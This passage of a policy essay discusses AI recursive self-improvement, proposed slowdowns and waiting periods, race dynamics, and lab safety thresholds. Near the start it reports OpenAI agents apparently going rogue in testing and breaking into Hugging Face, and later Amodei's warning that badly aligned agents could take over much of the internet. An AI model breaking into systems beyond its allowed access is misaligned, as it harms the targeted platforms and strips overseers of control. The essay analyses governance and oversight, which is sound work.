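Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, said in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that his company's agents already get similar results, and not even with the latest models. If he is right, that is another reason to doubt that the break-in is a sign of superintelligence, but it also means many more people could cause the next break-in.

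The choice of words determines who has to explain themselves. According to The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, some accounts say that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face after losing control of its own tools, while others say that AI "civilizations" did. A regulator can fine a company or inspect its laboratory, but it can't do either to a civilisation. Platformer adds that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much about the incident as it did. To someone who sees the incident as a failure of governance, that is a gap for legislators to close, but it hardly seems worth mentioning to someone who sees the incident as the arrival of superintelligence.

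In practice, people combine the two readings. The Texas congressman Greg Casar spoke of "absolute disaster" and in the same statement asked for independent safety tests and mandatory reporting of security incidents. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus agrees with Riemer and Peter that the system had set no goals of its own, and he cites an engineer who thought OpenAI's report read like marketing. He still considers the break-in a wake-up call and wants the industry to slow down or pause. Altman, who thinks the singularity has arrived, expects it to be "hugely positive".

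## What the framing implies for policy

By the autumn of 2026, much of the argument over AI policy was about recursive self-improvement. The economist Noah Smith thinks this is the wrong argument. In November, he wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an intelligence explosion is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He grants that an explosion would be "a very big deal". He says it depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, and that we will have to wait to find out.

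But he doubts that the debate helps anyone decide what to do. If an explosion is possible, slowing AI down would only postpone it, and alignment research couldn't keep up once it started. He also thinks AI's current steady progress may be just as dangerous. If he is right, governments can largely ignore whether an explosion is coming.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Smith borrows from Vinge the idea that an explosion can't be prevented. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought competition would keep progress going even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war and even art. Smith is a little more optimistic, and thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but not stop it completely.

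Vinge's argument explains why no country wants to stop alone. It doesn't show that countries couldn't stop together if each could check on the others. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, much as Vinge would have expected. But eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although few technologies offer a more compelling military advantage. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Training a leading AI model takes a great many advanced chips, which very few companies can make. In that respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to biological ones, but a finished model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

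Some people still hold Vinge's view. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause is "literally impossible" and that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Yet Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported a call to slow down in September 2026. Their support doesn't commit them to slowing down, though. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

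Anthropic's position is somewhere in between. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* states that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". But CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic also concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. So Anthropic and Smith disagree less about what is possible than about whether a mere slowdown would be worthwhile.

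### What a delay would buy

Smith calculates that if AI progressed at half its present speed, an intelligence explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037.

Halving the speed of AI progress about doubles the time left before an intelligence explosion, so a slowdown gains much more time if it starts early. If the explosion is due at the start of 2032, a slowdown that begins at the start of 2027 delays it by about five years, while one that begins at the start of 2031 delays it by only about one.

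Whether the extra years help depends on what drives progress in safety. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes six units of work, and that an explosion is two years away at the normal speed of AI development and four years away at half speed. If researchers complete two units a year whatever AI can do, they will have done four units before the explosion at normal speed and eight at half speed, so the delay gives them enough time. At the other extreme, each new model might allow certain discoveries, which researchers make almost at once, and then they are stuck until the next model arrives. They would complete four units at either speed, and the delay would be useless. If each source accounted for half the progress at normal speed, they would complete four units at that speed and six at half speed, which is just enough.

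Smith's dismissal of delay is right only if safety work is close to the second extreme, and some of it clearly isn't. Companies have to fix security holes, test models over long periods and train staff, and governments have to write laws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Fixing them takes time, even with AI to help. Automated safety research would also benefit from a delay, since the AI systems doing it would have longer to work.

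But AI capability matters too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing down now partly because models have become more capable. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers have something to study, and he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

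If Amodei is right, the best time for a delay is later than Smith's arithmetic suggests. Suppose a year of safety research produces one unit of progress with this year's models and three with next year's, and the explosion would come at the end of next year. At normal speed, researchers produce four units. At half speed, they have twice as long with each set of models and produce eight. If companies instead went at full speed and then stopped for two years just before the explosion, researchers would produce ten. But nobody knows where the threshold is, so a company that planned to stop just short of it might pass it.

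A delay also has effects beyond research. If the intelligence explosion would kill everyone, a two-year delay gives eight billion people two more years of life, which is a large benefit in itself. But if it would go well, people will die during the delay of diseases AI would have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Smith's point about alignment research supports delay. He argues that during an intelligence explosion, the superintelligent AI would do the alignment research and decide on its own values. If so, people have to do whatever alignment work they can before the explosion, which makes extra time more valuable.

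### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, he says, AI has been advancing much faster, mainly because AI helps build the next generation of AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports him. His second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those involved, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

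Under his September plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, admit outside evaluators, observe a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

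The speed limit is the part that depends most on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Freedom Bunker explains that Amodei compares this delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study a new model before using it to help build the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models this way, though it allows their use in safety research during that time.

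In the terms of Ord's analysis, a waiting period puts a floor under the generation time, which rules out a mathematical singularity. But it limits only how often the feedback loop turns, and each turn could still bring a large gain. If every turn doubled AI's capability, the most that capability could grow in a year would be:

| Waiting period | Most turns in a year | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
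| 14 days | 26 | 67-million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Training a leading model takes much longer than two weeks, so Anthropic's current rule probably does little to slow the company. The rule would matter in an intelligence explosion, but it would not be enough on its own. Its most useful feature may be the exemption for safety researchers, who get the best available assistant two weeks before their colleagues.

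An inspector could check compliance with a waiting period fairly easily by comparing the date a model finished training with the date it started doing research. Deciding which models count is harder, because a company could release a series of small updates, none of which advanced the frontier enough to trigger the waiting period.

Other politicians want bans. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The effect of Khanna's ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition included any AI that helps to build its successor, the ban would cover the assistants that write most of Anthropic's code. If it included only AI that builds a successor with no human involvement, the ban would cover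 something that no company can yet do, and a company could get round it by having one employee approve each step.

Amodei's other proposals raise questions of trust. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doesn't see how a law could write the requirement so that a determined company couldn't game it. He also writes that companies haven't given outside evaluators quite the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulators instead. He complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. A law might also come too late to test these concerns. Punto Informatico thinks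 one is more likely now that Democrats have won control of Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

### Preparations that have to come early

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a broader reason to keep considering an intelligence explosion, which is that some useful measures will only work if people take them before it starts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Human thought and parliamentary timetables can't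 speed up the way technology can. It is as if technology had advanced at its real pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Aligned superintelligence could help with many of the resulting problems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for it, because some problems will arrive first and some solutions will no longer be available afterwards. For example, before an explosion, no country knows whether it will come out ahead, so each has a reason to sign a power-sharing agreement that limits the winner and protects the losers. Once one country has clearly won, it has much less reason to sign. Slow institutions also need to start early, because a legislature that takes five years to change its procedures has to begin five years before it needs the new ones.

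They therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, so that no single government or company controls them. They also recommend building AI tools for negotiation and forecasting now, removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using AI, and starting work on laws for digital beings and for property in space. By the same reasoning, a problem can wait if nothing irreversible will happen before AI can help with it. This test is useful for governments with limited time, though they would have to guess which will come first.

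Most of this doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Forethought expects a century's worth of progress in a decade even without a software feedback loop, once AI can do the work of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the computing power available to run them grew 2.5 times. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI workers each year. If AI's total research effort matched humanity's and then grew at that rate, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. Progress may not keep pace with research effort, given the arguments about slow experiments. But the growth in effort comes from investment and ordinary engineering, so showing that the feedback from recursive self-improvement is weak wouldn't rule it out.

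This brings MacAskill and Moorhouse fairly close to Smith's last point, that steady progress may be as dangerous as an explosion. Smith notes that in about three years AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He also thinks steady progress could have sudden effects, because a new technology usually makes little difference until it is good enough to be worth buying, and then quickly transforms one kind of work. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the result a series of "little local Singularities". If he is right, a labour ministry would learn more from watching individual occupations than from an index of AI capability.

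Smith shows that governments should prepare for dangerous AI whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion. But whether one happens still matters, because it affects how much warning they get. Suppose a new danger appears in a mild form three years before it becomes serious. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law could respond in time. If progress were nine times as fast, the warning would shrink to four months, and the law would have to be in place already.

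### How bad is second place?

Talk of an intelligence explosion can also make the danger worse. If people believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the world, they have a strong reason to hurry and take less care.

A simple model shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose two equally matched companies can either race or be careful. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one races, its chance is 80%. Each company that races brings a 10% risk of a catastrophe. Winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. The table gives one company's average result under two beliefs about what coming second is worth.

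| What the companies do | If second place is worth 0 | If second place is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 90 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 72 | 86 |
| It is careful, its rival races | 18 | 76 |
| Both race | 41 | 73 |

If second place is worthless, each of two competing AI companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had been careful. If second place is nearly as good as first, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. The technology and its risks are the same in both cases, but believing that the winner gains a decisive advantage makes people think second place is worthless.

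Belief in a high risk of catastrophe discourages racing. If racing brought a 50% risk instead of 10%, and second place were still worth nothing, a company whose rival was careful would get a payoff of 40 by racing and 50 by being careful. It would still race if it expected its rival to, so the two would need an agreement they could verify, but neither would gain by breaking it. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument therefore encourages racing in people who accept its claim about a decisive advantage and ignore its claim about losing control.

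Public statements suggest that many people believe whoever builds powerful AI first will gain a decisive advantage. Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei himself calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't overtake during a slowdown. These statements don't show that the belief causes the race, because companies with customers and investors would have reason to hurry anyway.

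Amodei argues that a leading AI company such as Anthropic can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he concedes that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is not worth making if the leading company's practices are still inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he collects complaints about the company, including one about its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei now says that his strategy still works from second place, only less well. If he is right, Anthropic has less reason to stay in front than the remark implies.

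The size of a company's lead also limits how long it can wait. Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is half of a three-month lead. A company can do that once or twice on its own, but it can hardly wait 90 days after every model unless its competitors have to wait too. This is the best argument for requiring the waiting period by law. American companies can delay longer if they do it as a group, because a delay of a few months would still leave most of them level with China or ahead of it.

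### Measures that could replace the word

Lawmakers can discuss all of this without the word "singularity", and several other concepts, such as takeoff speed, are easier to measure. In 2018 Christiano proposed an economic test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes over twenty years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

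The test gives forecasters a definite question to disagree about without requiring them to define intelligence, but it is a poor warning signal. Economists could confirm a four-year doubling only after four years, and by then output might already be on its way to doubling within one year. Companies also adopt AI slowly, so a laboratory could have a dangerous system while the economy was still growing at 3% a year. If a catastrophe came before either doubling, the test would never give a result.

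Transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, is the broadest of these concepts. It includes the slow, accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes, which the idea of an intelligence explosion leaves out. But people usually recognise a revolution of that size well after it has begun, so a government couldn't use the term to decide when a rule takes effect.

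A more practical approach is to track how much AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that laboratories monitor the pace of software progress for early warnings, because progress might accelerate just as new dangers appear and old alignment methods stop working. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included thresholds for this speedup in their safety policies.

NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in spring 2025 that Anthropic had promised new protections for any model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that made AI progress accelerate too quickly. Anthropic's early 2026 policy instead sets the threshold at "dramatic acceleration", and the figure people argue about is a doubling of the pace.

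The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of AI research capability. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

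| Concept | What it measures | What reaching it would trigger | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed (Christiano's test) | How fast world output doubles | Nothing automatic | Dangers that come before AI changes the economy |
| Transformative AI | Effect on the world, compared with past revolutions | Nothing automatic | When to act |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | How much faster AI progress has become | A fuller argument that the risk is acceptable, and review by the company's leaders | Progress at other companies |
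| OpenAI's High level | How much AI helps each researcher | Stronger security | Whether progress as a whole speeds up |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Full automation, or progress five times as fast | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Most of the acceleration before that point |

The two companies would react differently to the same acceleration. Progress at twice the old pace might cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would be far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI would also learn of a fivefold acceleration rather late, because after three months it would already have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

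### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Neither company appears to have publicly declared that it has reached any of these thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is her personal judgment, based on her colleagues' findings and the text of Anthropic's policy. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

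The answer may depend on whether the policy counts total progress or only AI's contribution to it. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which is exactly the threshold. But METR attributes only about 80% of the increase to AI, so AI's own contribution falls short of a doubling. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the answer under either measure.

Anthropic's earlier judgement of its own position doesn't inspire much confidence. In February 2026 the company reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because its sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's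 conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

Even a well-measured threshold does little if a company can ignore it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the current policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company promises regular risk reports and gives its chief executive, its board and others the chance to veto big advances, but it doesn't promise to stop. It also lists rules it thinks the whole industry should follow, but doesn't commit to following them if others don't. Amodei now argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. The clearest way to act on that would be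 for someone outside the company to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and for the law to set the consequences.
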